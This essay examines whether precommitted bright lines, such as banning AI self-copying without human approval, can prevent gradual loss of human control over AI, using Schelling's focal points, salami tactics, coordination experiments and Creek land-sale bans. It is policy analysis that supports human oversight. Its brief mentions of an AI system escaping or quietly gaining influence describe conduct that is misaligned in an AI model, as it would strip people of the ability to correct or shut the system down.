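# Precommitted bright lines as a defense against incremental loss of control to AI

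## How a fixed line can stop gradual encroachment, and how it can fail

A bright line is a limit stated so plainly that any observer can tell whether someone has crossed it. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour is a bright line, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is not. Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed bright lines for artificial intelligence (AI), including a ban on AI systems copying themselves to other machines without human approval and a rule that only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons. Supporters hope such limits will help prevent a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems whose actions they do not want.

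People can lose control of an AI system gradually, by expanding its autonomy one permission at a time. Autonomy here means the extent to which the system acts and makes decisions without a person approving each step. A company might let an AI system prepare its payments, later let it send the small ones, and then raise the limit on what counts as small. Each change saves money and does no visible harm. Anyone who objects has to explain why this change is worse than the one everybody accepted last year. By the time people are alarmed by how much the system does on its own, the staff who once did the work may have left. One proposed remedy is precommitment, which means taking a step now that makes it difficult or impossible to change one's mind later.

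Hungary lost its democracy by small steps after the Second World War. In the election of November 1945, the Independent Smallholders' Party won 57 percent of the vote and the Communists 17 percent. With Soviet troops in the country, the Communists pressed the Smallholders to expel about twenty of their own deputies, which the party did in March 1946. Soviet forces arrested the party's general secretary, Béla Kovács, in February 1947, and Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy resigned under threats that May while he was abroad. By 1949 voters had only a single list of candidates. The Communist leader, Mátyás Rákosi, claimed that he had induced his rivals to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term at least as far back as that remark. Strategists now use it for any encroachment that gains power or territory in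 steps that are each too small to provoke resistance.

### Finding a shared place to resist

A Smallholder deputy who thought of refusing had to wonder who would refuse with him, and at which demand. People can sometimes answer such questions without talking to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gave an informal sample puzzles that they could win only by matching a partner they could not speak to. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two people picked at random would have matched about three times in four. In another puzzle, they had to meet somebody in New York City without having arranged a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon.

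Each of these answers is a focal point, an option that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. The expectation matters more than the option's merits. A husband who has lost his wife in a department store looks for the place where she will expect him to expect her to go, rather than the place where either of them would like to wait. Focal points also vary with the people involved. Schelling suspected that Grand Central was a popular answer partly because he had asked people in New Haven, Connecticut.

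His puzzles become more relevant to politics when the players want different things. In one version, matching on heads paid the first player $3 and the second $2, and matching on tails reversed the amounts. Fifteen of the 22 people in the second role still chose heads, accepting the smaller prize because they expected their partner to expect heads. In another, two commanders each had to draw the line on a map that their troops would occupy, knowing that a mismatch meant a fight. Most drew it along the river. Among those who didn't, 55 of the 56 possible pairings would have led to a fight. A group that would have preferred a stricter or looser limit may therefore still support the obvious one.

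The same experiments show how easily people lose a focal point. When Schelling asked two people with unequal incomes to divide a tax bill, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose equal shares, because the extra facts made the income-based split less obvious. He concluded that tacit limits must differ from their alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He thought "no gas" could serve as a limit in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. His samples were small and unscientific, but researchers have since tested the idea more carefully in the laboratory.

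For a limit to work as a rallying point, people need common knowledge of it, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If ten thousand people each notice that an official broke a rule, they may all stay at home because none of them can tell whether the others noticed. A public announcement can help even though they already know about the violation, because each person learns that the others know too. Schelling saw "spontaneous" revolts in a similar way. Where a government can easily destroy the leaders, people need a signal so plain that each can trust the others to act on it, since acting together is safer than acting alone.

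### Losing ground in small steps

Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* (1966), a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which is not yet going "in." Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He wades without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he keeps coming back. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

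The parents' rule sounded clear, but the child got round it by exploiting its details. Schelling thought nearly all commitments have this weakness, because nobody can define them exactly and enforcing them over trifles is absurd. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. An opponent can use that tolerance to send a patrol over the line, call it a mistake if anyone objects, and treat it as a precedent if nobody does. Schelling suggested building a reputation for sometimes reacting when one need not, much as a country that cannot string a tripwire along its whole border can still set occasional booby traps.

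The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines a fait accompli as imposing a limited gain without permission and hoping that the adversary will relent. It is like grabbing a man's wallet and betting that he will not fight to get it back, rather than shooting him for it or demanding it at gunpoint. Since the First World War, by Altman's count as Maass reports it, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 took place in a gray area, meaning a stretch of ambiguous border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. This fits the crises he examined in declassified documents, where governments looked for ways to advance without firing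 on the other side, but it does not by itself prove that vagueness causes land grabs, since states also tend to want the places whose ownership is unclear.

Long campaigns of repeated slicing are rarer than the metaphor suggests. Only about seven territorial disputes since 1918 look like one, including Germany's expansion in the 1930s and the contest over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Most land grabs are not followed by another. Maass used a formal model to work out when a state should attempt a first slice in the hope of more. The prospects are best when retaliation would hurt the rival badly, the gain is easy to make and hard to reverse, the rival does not fear further demands, and the state itself expects further opportunities. Several of these conditions could hold for growing AI autonomy without anyone planning it, since tasks are easy to hand over but hard to take back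 once the people who did them have gone, and each step looks like the final one.

Announcing a limit is not enough to stop a fait accompli. Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea." On September 4, 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that the "gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. Soviet leaders had already decided in May to send them, and the shipments continued. Altman puts more trust in tripwires, such as the Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War. The garrison could not have stopped an invasion, but any invader would have had to fight it. Of the 36 island seizures he counts since 1918, only the one in the Falklands led to war, and no third party fired a shot to defend any of the victims. A line seems much safer when its defenders themselves lose something if an opponent crosses it.

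### Binding an opponent and binding oneself

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the goddess Circe, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He hears the song and begs, but the ship sails past. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made the story the model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On Elster's account, a person binds himself by doing something now to make it more likely that he will carry out a decision later. The act must also set some process going in the outside world. Being tied up by a crew that cannot hear the song meets that condition, while a private resolution does not.

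Commitments against an enemy work differently because they are meant to influence someone else. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains that an army that burns the bridge behind it changes the enemy's calculation. The army can no longer retreat, so the enemy has to decide whether to advance into a certain battle. If the move works, the battle never happens. Ulysses was trying to restrain himself rather than influence the Sirens, so he needed the rope to hold and the people holding it not to share his temptation.

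Limits on AI are often precommitments against one's own later temptation. The companies that would have to stop at a limit profit from going further, and the governments that would enforce it want the economic and military gains, so both can be tempted to cross it without pressure from an enemy. The hardest part is therefore finding an enforcer who doesn't share in the gains. Rivalry adds another difficulty. A government may be willing to stop only if it believes its competitors will too, and in that case the limit must also be credible to them.

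In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew much of his earlier comparison between Ulysses and the makers of constitutions, arguing that they mostly try to bind rival parties and future generations rather than themselves. A legislature that passes a strict limit on AI today will likewise bind successors who know more about the technology and never agreed to the limit. Those successors may be right to want it removed, but a precommitment obstructs changes of mind that come from better information as well as those that come from temptation.

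*Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, uses a thought experiment to show how each concession can make the next one harder to refuse. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 percent less committed to pacifism. Gandhi accepts because he would still do no harm and could spend the money on good causes. When he gets a second offer of the same kind, he is slightly less attached to pacifism, so he has slightly less reason to refuse. He keeps accepting such offers until he is a killer. Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to choose a stopping point, such as 95 percent, before he takes the first pill, and to bind himself to it while he still wants to stop there.

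Ulysses returns to his old self once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, but Gandhi stays changed and has no regrets at the end of the sequence. Growing reliance on AI could be more like Gandhi's case if people who have delegated decisions for years lose the skill of making them, or stop minding that they no longer do. People would then need to set the limit before the first step, when they know least about where it should go.

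### What two groups need in order to resist

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled encroachment by a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. His model has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can survive a challenge from either group alone but falls if both challenge him. The groups differ in their interests and in their ideas of what a ruler may do, so an act that outrages one may seem acceptable to the other. As long as they disagree on what counts as a transgression, the ruler can wrong one group and share the proceeds with the other. Citizens can check him only if they agree on the limits and each group is willing to defend the other's rights as well as its own.

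Weingast's main illustration is England in the 1680s. Charles II moved against the Whigs, the party that had tried to exclude his Catholic brother from the throne, and the Tories let him. When the brother succeeded as James II, he turned on the Tories as well, and leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to replace him. The settlement of 1689 included a declaration that gave Whigs and Tories, who still disagreed about a great deal, a common list of acts that a king might not commit, such as suspending laws or keeping a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

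A small example shows what such a list can do against gradual encroachment. Suppose two groups face m more steps, including the current one, and each group loses 1 at every step. If both resist at the same step, each loses 3 and the encroachment ends. A group that resists alone loses 5 and fails, so it also suffers all the remaining steps. Judged on its own, no step is worth resisting, because a group loses 3 even if resistance succeeds and only 1 if it lets the step pass. But each group would lose m over the whole series, so joint resistance leaves both better off whenever m is more than 3.

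The trouble is that neither group knows what the other will do. Let p be the chance, in one group's judgment, that the other will join it. Resisting then costs 3 with probability p and 5 + m with probability 1 − p, while staying quiet costs m. Taking the decision by itself, the group should resist only if

3p + (5 + m)(1 − p) < m, which simplifies to p > 5/(m + 2).

| Steps left (m) | What joint resistance saves each group (m − 3) | Confidence needed that the other will join |
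|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15 | 25% |
| 8 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |

The required confidence rises as the steps go by, since there is less left to save and lone resistance costs as much as ever. Groups that wait for a clearer provocation will need to trust each other more when it comes. (The formula ignores the possibility of resisting together at some later step, which is a real reason to wait if the groups expect to be better organized by then.)

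Suppose that eight steps remain and that each group is certain the other will resist at one of them but doesn't know which. The chance that the other will resist at the first step is one in eight, or 12.5 percent, while 50 percent is needed. If neither resists, the chance at the next step rises to one in seven, but the chance needed rises to 56 percent. The chance remains too low at every later step. Two groups that are both determined to resist can therefore lose everything because neither can predict when the other will do so.

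A bright line helps by making each group more confident that the other will join in resisting at one particular step. Suppose both groups have publicly named the third step as the limit, when six steps remain, and each now puts the chance of the other joining at 80 percent. Each group then expects to lose 4.6 by resisting there and 6 by staying quiet. An encroacher who understands this will take two steps and stop, so each group loses 2 instead of 8 and neither has to fight. A later line is harder to hold. If the groups draw it when four steps remain, each needs 83 percent confidence that the other will join, and when only three remain, neither gains by defending it.

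The encroacher's best reply, which Weingast described, is to compensate one group fully for its losses from the steps. That group then has no reason of its own to give up 3 for joint resistance, and the other group loses its partner. Weingast's answer is that groups that expect to need each other again can treat a wrong to either as a wrong to both, and can refuse future help to a group that stands aside. With AI, the compensation may arrive without anyone arranging it, because some firms, professions and countries will gain from each increase in autonomy while others lose.

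### Four ways past a line

Altman argues that a red line is vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. People who want to get past a limit exploit these weaknesses by claiming exceptions, redefining its terms or working around it, or they can seek its repeal.

An exception permits a crossing but leaves the line formally in force. Exceptions often start with a sensible case, like the drunken soldiers at the border. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, catalogues ways one decision makes another more likely, and two of these mechanisms explain why exceptions spread. First, people tend not to bother opposing small changes, so a series of them can pass even if the same overall change would fail when proposed all at once. Second, people dislike treating similar cases differently. Voters who approve public money for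 secular private schools may soon have to pay for religious ones too, because excluding them comes to look like discrimination. This can happen even if many of the original supporters wanted to fund only secular schools. Similarly, when one company wins an exemption from an AI rule, a competitor can argue that equal treatment requires giving it one too.

Exceptions also damage common knowledge. After a few of them, a person who sees a crossing cannot tell whether others will regard it as a breach or as another permitted case. In the worked example, with six steps left, the line would fail if exceptions lowered each group's confidence from 80 percent to 60, even though most people would still expect resistance.

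Redefining the terms of a line changes what counts as crossing it, even though the wording stays the same. In the 1960s Israel promised that it would not be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, during talks on buying American fighter aircraft, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, took the position that a weapon nobody had tested or advertised had not been introduced. Under that reading, the promise still stood but no longer ruled out having a bomb. Schelling had described the general method in a footnote on bargaining, where he wrote that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can obscure it by finding several definitions for every term.

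Vague terms make gradual encroachment easier. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), describe slippery slopes as chains of argument in which accepting the reason for one decision makes it harder to reject the next. If a term has no sharp boundary, every new case differs only trivially from one already accepted. A requirement for "meaningful" human control over an AI system is vulnerable to this kind of argument. A requirement that a named person approve each action is less vulnerable, though people can still argue over what counts as approval.

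Outflanking means reaching the result a line was meant to prevent by a route the line does not cover. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, expecting to force the Western powers out. The Western powers supplied the city by air instead. Soviet commanders could have stopped the planes only by shooting at them, and they were not willing to start a war. In this case the West outflanked the blockade, but anyone can use the technique, for good ends or bad. Limits on nuclear technology have the same weakness. A ban on extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel does not prevent uranium enrichment, which also leads to a bomb.

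Crossing a line in secret has much the same effect as outflanking it, since nobody can rally against an act they haven't seen. *A Redline for Iran?* (Foreign Affairs, 2021) raised this problem as Iran's nuclear program advanced. Iran would probably still have needed a year or two to build a weapon that a missile could carry, but inspectors did not track that work, and it would have been harder for outsiders to detect and stop. Defenders may thus do better to draw the line at an earlier act they can observe, even one that is harmless in itself, than at the most dangerous act.

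Repeal is the open withdrawal or replacement of a line. Because it is public, defenders have an obvious moment to object, which is perhaps why people who want to remove a limit often try quieter methods first. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that commitments would be worthless if a declaration could undo them, and that a country that abandons one commitment weakens the others it wants to keep.

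However, Volokh describes how earlier decisions can make a limit easier to repeal. Suppose a city installs street cameras on the understanding that it will not keep the recordings. When someone later proposes keeping them and adding face recognition, the city has already paid for the cameras, so voters who would have rejected the whole system at its full price may accept the rest at the lower one. Laws also shape attitudes, since many people infer that if something is legal, it must be acceptable. By the time a legislature votes on repeal, the limit may have few supporters left, much as the later Gandhi does not want to be stopped.

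### The objection that lines are arbitrary

Critics of bright lines point out that they forbid harmless acts and permit harmful ones. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour forbids driving at 51 on an empty road but permits driving at 49 in fog outside a school. Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that every rule has this property, because the acts a rule covers never exactly match the reason behind it. A judge who could weigh each case on its merits would do better. This drawback could be considerable for AI. A ban on self-copying without approval would stop a harmless backup as well as a dangerous escape, and it would not stop a system from gaining influence while staying on one machine.

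Schelling replies by asking, "If not here, where?" A negotiator who has asked for 60 percent and retreats to 50 can stop there, because both sides can see why he would. If he retreats to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep retreating. Even if the reason for stopping at 50 is weak, he has none for stopping at 49. Judging each case on its merits also requires a judge whom everyone trusts and whose standards don't change. When the decision belongs to many people who have to act together, or to people whose judgment the earlier steps may already have changed, a crude limit can work better than a refined one that people fail to defend at the same time.

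This reply justifies having some line, but not every line. It is weakest for lines that forbid many useful acts, because each of those acts is an argument for an exception. A line is easier to defend where there is already a natural break between none and some. Schelling thought this was why not using atomic weapons was a workable limit in the Korean War, when no agreed ceiling on their size could have held. Poison gas only partly supports him. The main powers in Europe did not use it on the battlefield, but they also feared retaliation in kind. In China, Japanese forces repeatedly used gas against an army that could do little to retaliate with its own.

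## What experiments show about thresholds and gradual change

The few dozen informal replies Schelling collected to his puzzles suggested that people will settle for the obvious answer even when it favors their partner. Economists have since run similar games in laboratories, mostly with students playing for small sums. Players coordinate well on an obvious choice when it benefits everyone equally, but much less well when it benefits one side slightly more, which is a problem for any limit that burdens some parties more than others.

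### When the obvious choice favors one side

In one game from *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student each had to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building. The players would win money only if they chose the same one. When both stood to win the same amount, most people chose the Sears Tower. When the amounts differed slightly, the tower's fame influenced people's choices much less.

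In another game, players chose between two options labeled only X and Y, and won cash if their choices matched. When a match on either option paid each player $5, 76 percent chose X, so two players picked at random would have matched 64 percent of the time. The experimenters then added ten cents to one player's payment, so that a match on X paid the first player $5 and the second $5.10, and a match on Y reversed the amounts. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from tossing coins. Most players in each role had chosen the option that gave the extra ten cents to the other person. When the gap grew to $1 or $5, most players chose the option that favored themselves, and they still matched less than half the time.

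Crawford and colleagues suggest that people in these games reason only a step or two ahead of the partner they imagine, which economists call level-k thinking. Someone who expects the partner to try for the larger prize gives way. If the partner reasons the same way, both give way and they fail to coordinate.

Limits on AI would usually burden the parties far less evenly than this. A ban on self-replication would be a small burden for a company that runs its models only in its own data centers, and a much larger one for a company whose customers want software that spreads its work across many machines. Both companies might want some limit but favor different ones. Unequal burdens should do less damage if the only choice is between one proposed limit and none, provided that each party is better off with the limit. In the X and Y game, by contrast, the players chose between two options that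 were equally good for the pair, and each player had a favorite.

People may not think hard about ten cents, so *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) tested whether larger prizes improve coordination. They did when the two players gained equally, but made no difference when the players gained unequally. In the unequal games, players matched about as often as standard models predict for people who get no help from the labels. Several other experiments have found that labels are similarly weak in unequal games. In one of them, splitting the payoffs so that the players' common gain stood out improved coordination but did not remove the harm caused by their conflicting interests.

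The players in these games could not talk, whereas companies and governments can negotiate for years and compensate one another, so the results are a poor guide to treaty negotiations. They are more relevant to a sudden crisis in which several parties must decide separately whether an act has gone too far, and to whether a limit can become accepted without explicit agreement.

### Resisting a leader who shares the spoils

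The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have studied what happens when people who need to resist together can communicate. In *Coordinating Collective Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, they turn Weingast's model into a game played for money, called the collective resistance game. A leader can leave two responders alone, take from both, or take from one (the victim) and share the proceeds with the other (the beneficiary). The responders then decide simultaneously whether to challenge the leader. As in the model, they succeed only if both do.

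In an early version of the game, leaders left both responders alone only 7 percent of the time when the responders could not communicate. Letting them exchange messages raised this to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they wrote before or after the leader decided. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that joint resistance succeeded 15 percent of the time when communication was more restricted and 58 percent of the time when people could write what they liked. Unlike a bare signal, a free-form message lets a victim appeal to fairness and lets a beneficiary explain why the victim can count on help.

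Weingast expected groups that will need each other again to defend each other, but in laboratory experiments, repeated play with the same partners did far too little on its own to deter leaders from exploiting one responder at a time. Letting players communicate reduced the exploitation substantially. The most important message was the beneficiary's statement of what it intended to do. This makes sense, because everyone already expects the victim to want to resist. If the same is true of AI, promises to defend a limit will matter most when they come from the companies and countries that would profit if it were crossed, and a declaration signed only by those who would lose will deter very little.

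These games may not apply to companies, because companies decide collectively and the students played as individuals. Cason and Mui therefore ran the repeated game with a group in every role. Leaders exploited responders, and responders resisted, at the same rates as when individuals played. Real organizations differ from small groups of students in many ways, and they also face a harder problem. In the laboratory, everyone sees at once that the leader has taken the money and how much each person has lost, whereas a company that has let an AI system do more than it promised to allow may be the only party that knows. Even when laboratory players could see everything and talk freely, joint resistance failed in roughly two cases out of five.

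### How precisely people need to know the limit

Communication helps less when nobody knows where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups contribute money to avoid a collective loss, as countries might cut emissions to avoid a climate catastrophe. Groups cooperated when they knew how much they had to contribute in total, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much was enough to prevent the loss.

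In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same economists, Barrett and Dannenberg, then measured how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to undermine cooperation. At the University of Magdeburg in Germany, 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each player could put up to 20 chips into a common pool, paying €0.10 each for the first ten and €1 each for the rest. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others a computer picked it at random from a range centered on 150, after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, but they were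 not binding.

Every group could have made itself safe and would have gained by doing so. With the threshold somewhere between 140 and 160, for example, ten players who gave 16 chips each would have earned €32 apiece, compared with €20 if they had all given only their cheap chips.

The trouble lies in what a single chip is worth to the person who buys it. Suppose that the threshold may lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, and that the other players are giving their full share toward the top of that range. Each extra chip then reduces a player's chance of losing €15 by 1/R, so it is worth 15/R euros to him. It costs him €1 and returns €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. A selfish player will buy it only if

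15/R > 0.95, which simplifies to R < 15.8.

With a range of 10 chips, each player does better by contributing as long as the others do, but with a range of 20, each does better by holding back and letting the others contribute. The theory therefore predicts that contributions will collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually as the range widens, and the students' behavior came close to that.

| Threshold (chips) | What one more €1 chip was worth to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
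|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it completed the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss, and Barrett and Dannenberg found no statistically significant difference between that version and the one with a known threshold. In the 140-to-160 version, where the uncertainty on either side of the expected threshold was about 7 percent instead of about 3 percent, every group suffered the loss.

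The pledges bear on bright lines because every group could adopt its own target. A group that faced the 140-to-160 range could have agreed on 160 and treated it as the limit. Players did propose such targets, but those who faced the wider ranges said in a questionnaire afterwards they had chosen their proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute. Stated targets that nobody enforced did not make up for uncertainty about where the danger began. This is discouraging for AI, where companies often cannot tell whether a model has passed a dangerous level of ability.

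*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports a further test, in which some players received a warning during the game that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Cooperation again suffered when the uncertainty stayed large. A warning that reduced it to within 10 percent of the threshold's value improved cooperation, although some groups still failed. A warning that reduced it only to within 30 percent did not help. These figures differ from those in the Magdeburg experiment, as expected given the different rules. The cutoff of 15.8 chips also depends on the prices that Barrett and Dannenberg chose, so it does not transfer to a treaty. More generally, uncertainty undermines a limit when a party loses more from extra restraint than it gains from the resulting reduction in its own risk.

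The students had it easier than governments in some ways, because they were equally rich, faced the same prices and agreed on how bad the loss would be. The loss also happened automatically when a group fell short, which Barrett and Dannenberg compare to a punishment by nature. By contrast, a company that crosses an agreed limit on AI may suffer nothing unless somebody acts. However, the people who set the limit can place it at an act that everyone can recognize and attach a penalty to that act. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement where the threshold is uncertain. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it.

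### Whether people overlook small steps

All these experiments depend on the assumption that people notice what is happening. A common worry is that people don't notice gradual change, and that they accept in small steps what they would have rejected if it had come all at once. Four experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) seemed to confirm this.

In one experiment, 76 people, most of them students, judged estimates of the money in pictures of jars of pennies. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the truth. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far off. The jars always held about $10. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. For the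 other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. Gino and Bazerman reported that participants approved 52 percent of them after the gradual rise and 24 percent after the jump. In a second experiment with 74 people, they reported approval rates of 43 and 12 percent.

These results are no longer reliable evidence. In February 2025, Bazerman withdrew his support in a note on the Many Co-Authors page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative experiment, which did not confirm the original result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. Researchers started the Many Co-Authors project after others accused Gino of fabricating data in several papers, which she denies. Bazerman's entries on the page also state that Gino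 was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had access to the raw data.

Research on people's own misconduct is divided. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) argues that people become less ethical over time when their offenses grow gradually, because they find excuses for them. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they got the chance straight away than when they had first committed minor ones. Neither paper directly addresses how much misconduct people will tolerate from others, which is the most important question for a bright line.

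The case for bright lines can be made without this evidence, because the earlier example of two groups losing ground step by step did not depend on anyone failing to notice a step. The failed replication weakens the laboratory evidence that people will fail to notice AI systems gaining power little by little. It does not refute the claim, because looking at pictures of jars for part of an afternoon is very different from working for ten years at a company where each new employee takes the current arrangements as normal.

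### Conditions for a line to hold

The results that still stand suggest that the parties should settle who bears the burden of a limit before anyone approaches it. If ten cents can keep two students from choosing the same letter, rival companies are unlikely to agree, without talking, on a rule that makes one of them give up a product. They will probably have to name a single limit openly and perhaps compensate whoever gives up the most. The parties that would gain from a breach should state in advance that they will resist one, and all the defenders need a way to talk freely as soon as they suspect a breach.

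In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the range of uncertainty about the limit that still allows cooperation grows in proportion to the possible loss. If the students had stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the range could have been nearly 32 chips wide, and the groups that failed with a range of 140 to 160 would have had good reason to cooperate. The possible loss from AI is enormous, which should allow for more uncertainty. But a company that is ahead of its competitors also gives up a lot by holding back, and one that considers the danger slight will act as though the loss were small. A ban on a recognizable act avoids much of the dispute over how large the loss would be.

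Finally, somebody has to impose the penalty. In the threshold games a computer took the €15, so no player had to decide whether punishing a partner was worth it. Cason and Mui's responders had to decide for themselves, and many let the leader keep the money. None of these games lasted longer than a laboratory session, so they cannot show whether defenders or their successors will keep enforcing a limit for years at a loss to themselves.

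## Land-sale bans among the Creek, the Cherokee and the Māori

In the nineteenth century, the Creek and Cherokee of the American Southeast and many Māori in New Zealand were losing land to settlers. They agreed on a place to stop and banned further sales. They enforced the bans for years and killed some of their own leaders for breaking them. They still lost most of their land, but the bans affected how they lost it and, in some places, how soon.

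### The Creek Nation and William McIntosh

The Creek, or Muscogee, a confederation of towns across what are now Georgia and Alabama, did not ban land sales until they had already given up land several times. The National Park Service's *Creek Indian Land Cessions* lists seven treaties by 1814 in which they gave up land, beginning with a stretch of the Atlantic coast in 1739. In July 1817 the chiefs met a new federal agent and agreed to one more small cession. According to Antonio Waring's introduction to *Laws of the Creek Nation*, they also made a law at that meeting punishing with death anyone who sold more land to the Georgians. People later said that William McIntosh had proposed the law.

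McIntosh was a celebrated warrior, a tavern keeper, one of the nation's five great chiefs and a first cousin of George Troup, who became governor of Georgia. In 1821, four years after the law, the Creek ceded the land between the Ocmulgee and Flint rivers. Georgians had bribed McIntosh to help, and Waring thinks the Creek would probably have executed him then if they had known. Two years later he tried to bribe Cherokee chiefs to sell their land, and put the offer in writing. The Cherokee leader John Ross exposed him in open council and sent the letter to Big Warrior, head chief of the upper Creek towns.

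In 1824, as federal commissioners prepared to ask for the rest of the Creek land in Georgia, Creek leaders again proclaimed their law against land sales. They warned that it applied even to Big Warrior, McIntosh and Little Prince, the nation's head chief. The upper towns, in Alabama, resolved to follow the Cherokee example and not sell "one foot of land," and a Montgomery newspaper printed their declaration.

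The commissioners, Duncan Campbell and James Meriwether, met about two hundred chiefs at the town of Broken Arrow that December, while between six and ten thousand other Creek looked on. Their journal, printed in American State Papers' *Treaty with the Creeks at the Indian Springs*, records that the chiefs refused in writing to sell any more land. The council had banned private talks with the commissioners, but McIntosh met them at night. One witness described him sitting between them on a log while they told him what to say the next day. After others reported the meetings, the council removed him as its speaker, and he escaped through a window. The commissioners then suggested sending the crowd home and continuing indoors with a few selected chiefs, but the council insisted on meeting in the public square, in front of everyone. Two days later it refused to trade the whole Creek country for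 $500,000 and an equal area west of the Mississippi.

The commissioners had told the council that the declarations against selling bound nobody, because only a full council could make law for the nation. A few weeks later Campbell was in Washington, asking permission to deal separately with the chiefs in Georgia. Secretary of War John C. Calhoun replied that President Monroe would not allow it. If McIntosh could sell without the nation's assent, Calhoun reasoned, any individual could sell the land he occupied. The commissioners could try again, but only with the nation as a whole.

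They called a new meeting for February 1825 at Indian Springs, where McIntosh owned a resort. Opothle Yoholo, speaking for the upper towns, told them that the chiefs present had no authority to sell. On February 12, McIntosh and 51 others signed anyway. Only six were headmen, and McIntosh was the only member of the National Council among them, according to the *Encyclopedia of Alabama*'s *William McIntosh*. The federal agent, John Crowell, warned Calhoun the next day that the signers came from 8 of the nation's 56 towns. The signers had agreed to give up all the Creek land in Georgia and about three million acres in Alabama for $400,000 and an equal area in the West. McIntosh was to get another $25,000 for two reserves he claimed. The Senate approved the treaty, and the new president, John Quincy Adams, ratified it in March.

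The Creek council met in late April and sent out the Law Menders, a police force it had set up at McIntosh's urging. On the night of April 30 they surrounded his house and set it on fire. They let the women, children and white guests leave, and killed McIntosh. They also killed two other signers.

Troup called this murder and denied that any such law existed. In January, McIntosh's son Chilly, who had been the council's clerk, had given him a handwritten *Copy of laws of the Creek Nation*. It contains more than fifty laws, on subjects from horse trades to the remarriage of widows, but no ban on selling land. Troup added a note at the end that no other laws had any authority. Waring is not persuaded, because the Creek kept many laws only in memory and the chiefs who ordered the execution had no doubt about this one. The Georgians never published the list, and Waring suspects this was because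 one of its laws prescribed death for lies that disturbed the nation, which would have been enough to condemn McIntosh. Even so, Troup could not have made this argument if the Creek had written the ban down.

### What the United States annulled

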